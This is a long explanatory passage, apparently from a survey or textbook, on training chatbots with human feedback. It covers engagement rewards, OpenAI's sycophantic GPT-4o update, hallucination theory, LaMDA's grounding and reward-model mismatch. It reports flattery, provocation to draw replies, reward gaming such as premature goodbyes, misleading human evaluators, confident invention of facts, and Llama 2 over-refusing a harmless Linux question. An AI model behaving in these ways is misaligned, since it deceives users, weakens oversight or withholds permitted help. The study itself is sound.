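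Likelihood training improved engagingness when the training examples were better. A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on Reddit beat Meena 53% of the time. After fine-tuning on conversations in which workers showed personality, empathy and knowledge, it beat Meena 75% of the time. Fine-tuning also lowered perplexity on those conversations. Both stages used the same objective, so the gain came from the choice of training data.

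The test also helped BlenderBot nearly tie with people. The conversations began with "Hi!" and rarely went beyond hobbies and pets. In 100 of them, the model used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. Raters who read one short conversation at a time would not notice this habit, but a returning user would. Unlikelihood training cut the count to 60 and gave the highest humanness score in the table, but it did not make the model more engaging. Roller and colleagues did not believe their model was close to human conversation.

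### Which comments get replies

Raters in a pairwise test imagine continuing someone else's conversation. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead used records of what people actually responded to. They built 133 million pairs of Reddit comments and trained models to predict which comment in a pair got more replies or more upvotes. Comments posted early or in popular forums get more of both, so the team paired only comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other.

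The probability a dialogue model assigned to a comment was a poor predictor of the response the comment would get. Even a simple score based on which words the comment contained was a better predictor. Comments with words such as "lol", "wow" and "nice" tended to get little response, while questions often led to longer discussions. This fits the earlier finding that a model's most probable reply is often dull.

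Some kinds of response were also only weakly correlated with each other. The number of direct replies had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the length of the discussion that followed, but only 0.35 with upvotes. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who upvote a comment may feel no need to answer it. A developer who rewards engagement therefore has to choose which kind of response to reward.

### Early rewards from user reactions

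In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on the reactions that users show without being asked. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, then applied reinforcement learning to this fixed dataset. Training offline let them inspect a chatbot before anyone talked to it.

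Their reward combined seven parts with nearly equal weights. Four came from the user's messages: positive sentiment, a change from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words, and the number of times the user typed "ha". The other three were the length of the conversation, the similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply, and whether the reply was a question. They divided the reward by 2 and subtracted the policy's KL divergence from the likelihood-trained model, which is equivalent to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 2$.

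Without the KL term, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens. It greeted one user with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." With the term, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Workers rated the chatbots from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. These ratings summed to between 10.6 and 11.9 for methods without the KL term and between 14.0 and 14.7 for methods with it. The improvement was significant, but 14.7 out of a possible 35 is still a poor score.

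The comparison with the likelihood-trained starting model is more relevant to the case for human feedback. Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions from users than the starting model but did not improve the quality ratings. They attribute this lack of improvement to the rewards, which they think do not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

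They also trained chatbots on one part of the reward at a time. Rewarding positive sentiment gave the highest total rating, 15.4, compared with 13.6 for conversation length and 13.0 for users' explicit votes, which were too rare to teach the chatbot much. The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so sentiment's lead over most of the other rewards is uncertain.

### Longer conversations and returning users

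Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developers tested rewards on its users. They used a 6-billion-parameter chatbot fine-tuned on novels, because training on standard conversation datasets had made it bland. For each message, the chatbot generated four replies, and a small reward model chose which one to send. This tests a learned reward without reinforcement learning, since the chatbot's parameters stay the same.

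One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a new one. A third predicted both together. The developers assigned new users at random to one of these reward models or to none and followed them for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

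| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The uncertainty in each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance. The figure for continuing, however, is clearly lower than the one for doing both. One possible explanation is that some replies keep people typing by leaving them unsatisfied. These users may complain, correct the chatbot or repeat the question, and then not come back the next day.

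Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

A reward for continued conversation can also make a chatbot less pleasant. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies that a later version of BlenderBot had sent to the public, along with what users wrote next. They trained classifiers to predict different user reactions, then generated 20 candidate replies to each message and kept the one with the highest score. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary model, and a language model checked them for undesirable behavior. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

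| How the reply was chosen | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User will answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User will write at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User will show joy in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that users would answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% and did not make workers like the replies better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people can get them to answer. Choosing replies that would bring joy cut the controversial share to 8.5%, and workers significantly preferred those replies. The percentages seem to come from only about 200 replies per method, so the rise is only suggestive, though the fall is less likely to be due to chance.

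Replies chosen to draw long answers had the largest lead, even though more of them were unfriendly. A worker comparing single replies may like a bold opinion that would be tiring over a whole evening. Pang and colleagues point out that controversy is not always bad, since a chatbot that avoids it may also avoid serious subjects.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Companies have since trained widely used products on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, where users can react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts because their meaning is clear and people who gave more of them were more likely to return. When hearts' share of a new user's feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people who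 already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back.

Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict heart reactions from users. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, but none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts. The researchers then trained new versions on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, with a KL penalty, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

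| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both models trained on hearts learned to end conversations too soon. The model with the lower weight on hearts answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day, while the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn. Both also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without the reward for hearts. Pang and colleagues' experiment had almost the opposite outcome, with a reward for getting an answer leading to provocation.

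The live gains are also small in absolute terms. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so an increase of 28% means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent when they calculate significance, but one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This matters most for the 9.7% result. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The tone became more positive, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

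Another team at Meta relied more on paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the researchers trained the main reward model on these rankings. They removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies by these features. They then trained the next version with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

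Seven of the eight versions released to the public from July 2024 increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth, both company measures. This is good evidence that using annotators' judgments of engagingness can increase engagement among real users. The tests don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because each version also had new fine-tuning data, and some could generate images.

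Nie and colleagues also tried to use people's behavior directly, but found it noisy even after extensive filtering. They dropped three of five signals, including hearts and written comments, and kept whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They used these two only to select examples for fine-tuning, and they call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

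### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. It became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. OpenAI, which was serving 500 million people a week, published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT combined changes involving user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

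An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its replies before reinforcement learning and is frank in the rest. The primary reward is 0.2 higher for frank replies, while the thumbs reward is 0.1 higher for flattering ones. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy depends as follows on how the developer weights the two rewards:

| Weight on thumbs | Weight on primary reward | Flattering replies |
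|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 8.4% |
| 75% | 25% | 29.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 64.9% |

With equal weights, frank replies still earn a higher total reward than flattery, but flattery is already about 18 times as common as with the primary reward alone. A developer who only checked which kind of reply scored higher would miss this increase.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations in subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. In live tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested it by hand said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk. The company had to choose between the favorable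 results and the testers' vague unease, and it released the model. The AI newsletter Interconnects expressed some sympathy for this choice, since strange models are common in development and it is hard to say what is wrong with them.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

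The live tests had a basic weakness because they measured approval through thumbs and side-by-side preferences, and thumbs were also part of the reward. If users like to hear that they are right, a sycophantic model scores well on both the reward and the tests, so the error that training introduced shows up as an improvement. Perplexity is a weak check on likelihood training for the same reason. The hand testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

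OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published an experiment that removes the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and keeps the other changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### What flattery does to users

These cases suggest that people often reward flattery when they judge one reply at a time. Users in OpenAI's live tests liked the update, and Meta's reward model for hearts gave high scores to warm, encouraging replies. After a user expressed thanks, it scored a wish for a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity" above a plain good wish. This does not mean that people want to be misled, because warmth and agreement usually come together in such data, and a heart does not show which one the user liked.

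OpenAI said the updated model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company linked this behavior to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. It also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before, and that this use had not been one of its main concerns. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, prompted by a *New York Times* article about people who began to spiral after a chatbot's answers, likewise describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas. These cases show that such harm can happen, but not how often it does or what would have happened without the chatbot. Finding out would take an experiment that assigns people to frank or flattering versions and compares their decisions and relationships some weeks later.

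### Whether the signal is to blame

A defender of RLHF can reply that all these failures come from badly chosen signals. Pang and colleagues' experiment supports this. With the same chatbot and selection method, 24.5% of replies were controversial when they were selected for a predicted answer from the user, and 8.5% when they were selected for predicted joy. Neither that experiment nor Chai's used reinforcement learning, so it cannot have caused the differences between signals. At OpenAI, the primary reward that had restrained sycophancy was itself part of reinforcement learning.

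OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Chai's results offer some support for this plan, since the reward that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least.

But choosing a better signal is hard. Han and colleagues chose hearts with care, checked them against retention and confirmed that their reward model predicted live results, yet their assistant still learned to say goodbye repeatedly. The strength of the optimization also mattered, because at the lower weight they saw no repeated goodbyes and much less loss of helpfulness. They suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, which might allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and prevent one in reply to a greeting.

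Long-term signals such as retention are slow to measure and hard to trace to particular replies. Measuring 30-day retention requires keeping users on the same version of the system for all 30 days, and by then a user may have received hundreds of replies. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are.

One concession in the reply is that a reward for approval encourages a model to flatter people more often than its training examples do, while likelihood training does not. If the KL penalty is weak, a slight preference for praise can become a fixed habit. RLHF can therefore serve users better or worse than imitation, depending on the quality of the reward, so the choice of signal is part of the method and can't be left until afterward.

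Even a perfect measure of retention would not measure how much a chatbot benefits its users. A lonely person may return every day to a chatbot that makes the loneliness worse, while a climber who bought crampons after a chatbot warned about ice may never open the app again. To reward that warning, a developer needs a judge who knows that it is true and that the climber needed to hear it.

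## Groundedness

To judge groundedness, a rater only has to find a source that supports the claim. For example, a rater who does not know whether the top of Ben Nevis is icy in January can look it up. This is easier than establishing that the claim is true or that the user needed to hear it.

### Support, truth and informativeness

For LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues called a reply grounded if known sources support its claims about the outside world, and they counted only supported replies as informative. Suppose a chatbot tells a climber, "Fresh snow fell on the summit this morning." If this is true and useful but no one has published it, the reply is neither grounded nor informative by these definitions. A reply that repeats an error from a respected atlas counts as both, although it is false.

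Thoppilan and colleagues do not require a source for claims the chatbot makes up about its own persona, such as having baked three cakes last week. They also measure what share of the replies that make claims about the world give the web addresses of their sources. This measure, called citation accuracy, excludes well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs.

Researchers often call a plausible false statement a hallucination, but some define the word by whether the statement is supported, rather than whether it is true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a theoretical framework in which a fact is a statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

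### Plausible claims without support

Thoppilan and colleagues point out that a language model given the opening of a news article continues it with confident statements in a brisk journalistic style. The style is easier to learn than a particular fact because thousands of articles share it, while the fact may appear in only one of them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that likelihood training would lead models to make false statements even if, unlike in the *Guernica* example, the training data contained none. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

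Their argument starts from a classification task. Half of the statements in it are true ones from the training distribution, half are plausible errors chosen at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

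$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate on the classification task, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones and has a classification error rate of 50%. With $\delta = 0$, the formula gives a minimum error rate of $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

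A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. For a language model, $\delta$ compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often they occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so likelihood training tends to remove the difference. A model could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be badly calibrated and predict text poorly. A model that exactly reproduced the distribution of error-free data would also make no errors, but learning that distribution would take an impractical amount of data.

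A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as the rules of spelling, from other examples, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. They use Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is approximately the share of observations that have occurred only once. For example, if 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are about people who came up only once, about a fifth of further mentions should be about someone new.

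The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from the 20%. The correction for limited data is about 12 percentage points with a million examples and 1.5 with 100 million, so the result is weak for small datasets.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10% right. The first model scores 600 and the second scores 640.

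| Points for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 640 |
| −1 | 600 | 280 |
| −9 | 600 | −2,600 |

Without a penalty, the guesser scores 40 points more and makes 360 false statements. Less accurate guesses would also have a higher expected score than "I don't know", because any chance of a point is better than none. This is true even of a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

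Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalties of 1 and 9 in the table correspond to thresholds of 50% and 90%.

Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an honest "I don't know" below a reply with false claims. Even a developer who never trains on a benchmark may keep the training methods that raise scores on it. How much this contributes to hallucination is an open question, because the work is "entirely theoretical", as Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, says in a talk of the same title.

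### Imitating a better-informed writer

In a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described another cause. His example was a supervised fine-tuning question that asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from what it knows. Otherwise, likelihood training still raises the probability of the answer, so even a correct example can teach the model to make things up. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* likewise traces the problem to a human writer who may know more than the model.

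Removing false examples does not help here, because whoever writes the examples would have to know what the model knows, which differs from one model to the next. A small model that imitates the replies of a larger one has the same problem. Schulman proposes using examples to show a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

An experiment by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *TruthRL* supports the diagnosis. They fine-tuned two models on correct answers to factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. When the models had no search results to consult, the share of false answers rose from 48.1% to 75.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 44.5% to 71.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both models also gave fewer correct answers after fine-tuning, so making up answers may not be the only problem.

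Supervised training did better when the target answers depended on which questions the model could answer. In another version, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the target with "I don't know" if none was correct. This reduced Qwen's false answers to 21.9%, but its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 14.5% because it often abstained on questions it could have answered.

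### LaMDA

LaMDA's developers used human examples, human labels and a search tool to address unsupported claims. They first pretrained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of text to test the effect of size alone. Larger models gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies. Their replies were also better grounded, perhaps because the models could memorize more uncommon facts, but groundedness stayed far below the human level. Safety hardly improved. Making a model larger also cannot keep it up to date on facts that change, such as an athlete's age.

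For quality, crowd workers then held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. For safety, workers labeled 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. For groundedness, they steered 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns toward factual subjects, wrote search queries to check LaMDA's claims, and corrected its replies to fit what they found. If three workers already knew a claim to be true, nobody had to check it. In another 1,000 conversations with 9,000 turns, workers marked whether LaMDA's own queries and corrections were right.

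LaMDA learned to predict the quality and safety labels as if they were extra words at the end of a reply. In use, it generates several candidates, drops those with a low predicted safety, and picks the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

The developers also used these predictions to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining data, and fine-tuned the model on them.

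After drafting a reply, LaMDA begins the search step by writing a query for a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator). It uses the results to write either another query or the final reply. In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's draft included the claim that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible, because Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, after Miró's active years had ended. LaMDA's searches found no support for the claim but turned up Gascoigne's earlier practice of Japanese flower arrangement, which the final reply mentioned instead, with a link.

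On 784 test conversations, the largest LaMDA model reached 73.2% groundedness and 65% citation accuracy, so more than a quarter of its replies with claims about the world lacked support. The model was more informative than crowd workers without a search tool but far less informative than workers who had one. Even the workers with the tool may be a weak standard, since they had little training and no reward for good replies. In a separate test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain. Workers rated 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% for the model before fine-tuning, but about 30% of LaMDA's replies contained facts that the workers could not trace to a known source.

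LaMDA learned by maximum likelihood to imitate the workers' searches and corrections and to predict their labels. This is good evidence that human judgments and retrieval can make a chatbot more grounded without reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much of the gain came from searching, because fine-tuning for quality and safety had already raised groundedness before LaMDA learned to use the tools.

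### Rewards for following a source

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to stay close to a given text. *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* (2023) trained a small language model this way with PPO. The reward was a weighted combination of two automatic scores, one for word overlap with a human reply and one for similarity in meaning to the source. An expert's comparisons of 25 pairs of replies for each of two datasets were used to set the weights. Even with the best weights, the reward correlated only weakly with the expert's judgments, at 0.23 and 0.29.

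On FaithDial, where the source contains little beyond the answer, word overlap with the source rose from 75.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 94.7 after reinforcement learning, while overlap with the human replies fell from 13.7 to 12.8. The model had learned to copy the source. When a user who hoped to become an accountant asked about accounting, it copied the whole definition, which was grounded but not very conversational. Copying everything is less useful on the other dataset, MultiDoc2Dial, because its sources are longer and mostly irrelevant to the question. There, overlap with human replies rose from 25.4 to 31.2 and overlap with the source hardly changed.

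Word overlap with the source is a poor test of whether the source supports a reply, because a reply can repeat the source's words and still contradict it. When asked whether adults with a learner permit may drive unsupervised, both models quoted the rule that forbids it, but the supervised model first answered "Yes" and the model trained with both scores first answered "No". These results come from automatic scores and examples, so they do not show whether people would find the replies better supported.

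### Rewards for factual accuracy

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on prompts from real conversations. They collected up to ten web pages for each prompt, and another language model compared every reply with passages from those pages. The reward was 0 if that model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

The table compares this reward with other training methods for the 8-billion-parameter model. The middle two columns give the percentage of false or unsupported claims in long replies and the percentage of short questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures general quality, so a higher score is better.

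| Training | Long replies | Short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Supervised, on the most accurate replies | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO, accurate against inaccurate replies | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Reward for having no contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

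Rewarding the share of supported claims made replies more accurate but much less useful. The model could raise this share by adding true but irrelevant statements or by sticking to generalities. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for such padding if the reply still contains an error. In biographies, this reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, and nearly all of the reduction was in false or unsupported claims, since the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

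"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. The KL penalty keeps the model from saying it every time, because the best policy preserves the relative probabilities of replies with equal rewards. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative replies. With a suitable penalty, it abstained on 55.2% of questions about obscure facts, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When instructed to guess, it could still answer about as many of these questions correctly as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

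This reward requires less than groundedness does. A chatbot could claim there is a lake under the summit of Ben Nevis and get full reward if none of the pages ruled it out. The evaluation of long replies was stricter, since it required evidence for each claim. The model improved greatly on that too.

### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Wei and colleagues treated "I don't know" as a separate outcome, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. They compared this with a reward that gives −1 for either abstaining or answering falsely. The table shows the results for the Llama model on CRAG, this time with search results in the prompt.

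| Training | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests. The three-way reward more than halved the false answers. The model got 74% of the questions it answered right, compared with 53% before training. It also answered a larger share of all questions correctly, so the improvement did not come only from abstaining more.

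Giving the original model search results without this training raised its accuracy from 40.1% to 48.8%, but false answers fell only from 44.5% to 43.5% because the model also abstained less. DPO left false answers at 43.7%. Repeating DPO on fresh replies reduced them to 29.5% after three rounds, but they rose again in the fourth.

The reward for abstaining sets how sure a model should be before it answers. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so a reward of $a$ for abstaining implies a threshold of $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values:

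| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

The paper recommends a reward of 0 for "I don't know" because it gives the largest difference between correct and false answers. But the model with that reward was trained to maximize this difference, so the comparison favors that model. If "I don't know" were worth half a point in the final score, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm a false answer does, so a medical chatbot should probably abstain more readily than one that helps with a pub quiz.

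Training with GRPO can make a model abstain too often. GRPO rewards a reply relative to others for the same prompt, and on a hard question all the replies in a group may be false except for one "I don't know". Abstaining is then the best reply in the group, however small its reward, as long as false answers get less. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominated early training and that models trained with a fixed three-way reward often ended up abstaining on every question. To prevent this, *KARL* uses a reward that depends on what the model can currently answer.

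Wei and colleagues' model did not collapse in this way, probably because it could answer enough of the training questions. Groups with at least one correct answer made abstaining less likely. When they replaced the language model judge with a simple rule-based check, the model abstained 96% of the time and got nothing right. A check that fails to recognize correct answers would make every question look too hard. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that moderate fixed rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

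### Raters who cannot check a claim

These rewards rely on web pages or known answers, whereas ordinary RLHF relies on a labeler's choice between two replies. If the labeler lacks the information to check the replies, RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", as Schulman put it. Schulman also noted that a ranking does not show how much worse the losing reply is, which makes it hard for a model to learn when a guess is worth the risk.

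In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval of a model's replies but not necessarily their correctness. Evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF and accepted false answers more often. On a question-answering task, they were more often 100% confident that incorrect arguments were correct. A model trained on a different reward misled people far less often, so the researchers blame flaws in the original reward.

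Reward models can also discourage honest doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements that expressed certainty and −1.86 to statements that expressed doubt. A model trained on such scores would learn to state its guesses as plain facts. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the texts that raters rejected. Reinforcement learning may harm calibration too. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterward.

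In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reward for general quality came from a language model rather than from people, but it had a similar weakness. It gave more weight to detail than to accuracy, and correcting a factual error in one reply raised that reply's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on this reward increased the share of false or unsupported claims in long replies from 61.9% to 65.4%.

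Training on human preferences helps against falsehoods that labelers recognize. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Access to evidence may also help. In Wei and colleagues' tests across four benchmarks, an RLHF baseline raised the Llama model's rate of false answers from 53.1% to 57.8% without search results but lowered it from 54.1% to 49.6% with them. Qwen's rates moved in the same directions, but only by about one percentage point. Evidence is not always enough, since RLHF made InstructGPT invent more facts even on tasks where labelers could check the reply against the prompt.

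Labelers also have to use the evidence. Suppose a user asks how many people climbed Ben Nevis last year. One reply says that the model has no reliable figure, and another gives a precise but invented one. Suppose also that labelers who check always choose the honest reply, while 70% of the others choose the invented figure. If 10% of labelers check, the invented figure wins 63% of comparisons. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially gave both replies equally often would give the invented figure 99.5% of the time. The honest reply wins most comparisons only if more than about 29% of labelers check, so developers may have to give labelers a search tool, as LaMDA's did, and pay them for the extra time.

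## The reward model as an imperfect metric

Even if labelers checked every claim, a reward model trained on their choices could still score replies wrongly, because developers fit it to a limited number of comparisons that particular people made between replies from particular models. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward replies with high scores, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. Progress with RLHF therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores replies that nobody has compared, just as progress with ROUGE depended on how well word overlap matched quality.

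### Accuracy, reward and evaluation

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch. Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, the reward the policy earns in training, and the finished model's evaluation results. They commonly treat a rising reward as a sign of a better model. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but later experiments show that a gain in one of these measures does not always bring a gain in the next.

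Training with an accurate reward model can fail to raise the reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. One ranked every pair of replies correctly but gave the policy's likely replies almost the same score. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, on both that model's score and the true reward. Nearly equal scores make the policy gradient small. If two equally likely replies score 0.50 and 0.51, for example, the gradient gives them weights of only −0.005 and +0.005.

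Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can also produce policies that perform very differently. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges that write out their reasons before choosing between replies. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the other's average score collapsed.

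The reward rose steadily in both runs, so it did not reveal the collapse. Lambert and Calandra give a more familiar example of a reward that does not match what users want. A chat version of Llama 2, trained with RLHF, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program.

### Unfamiliar replies

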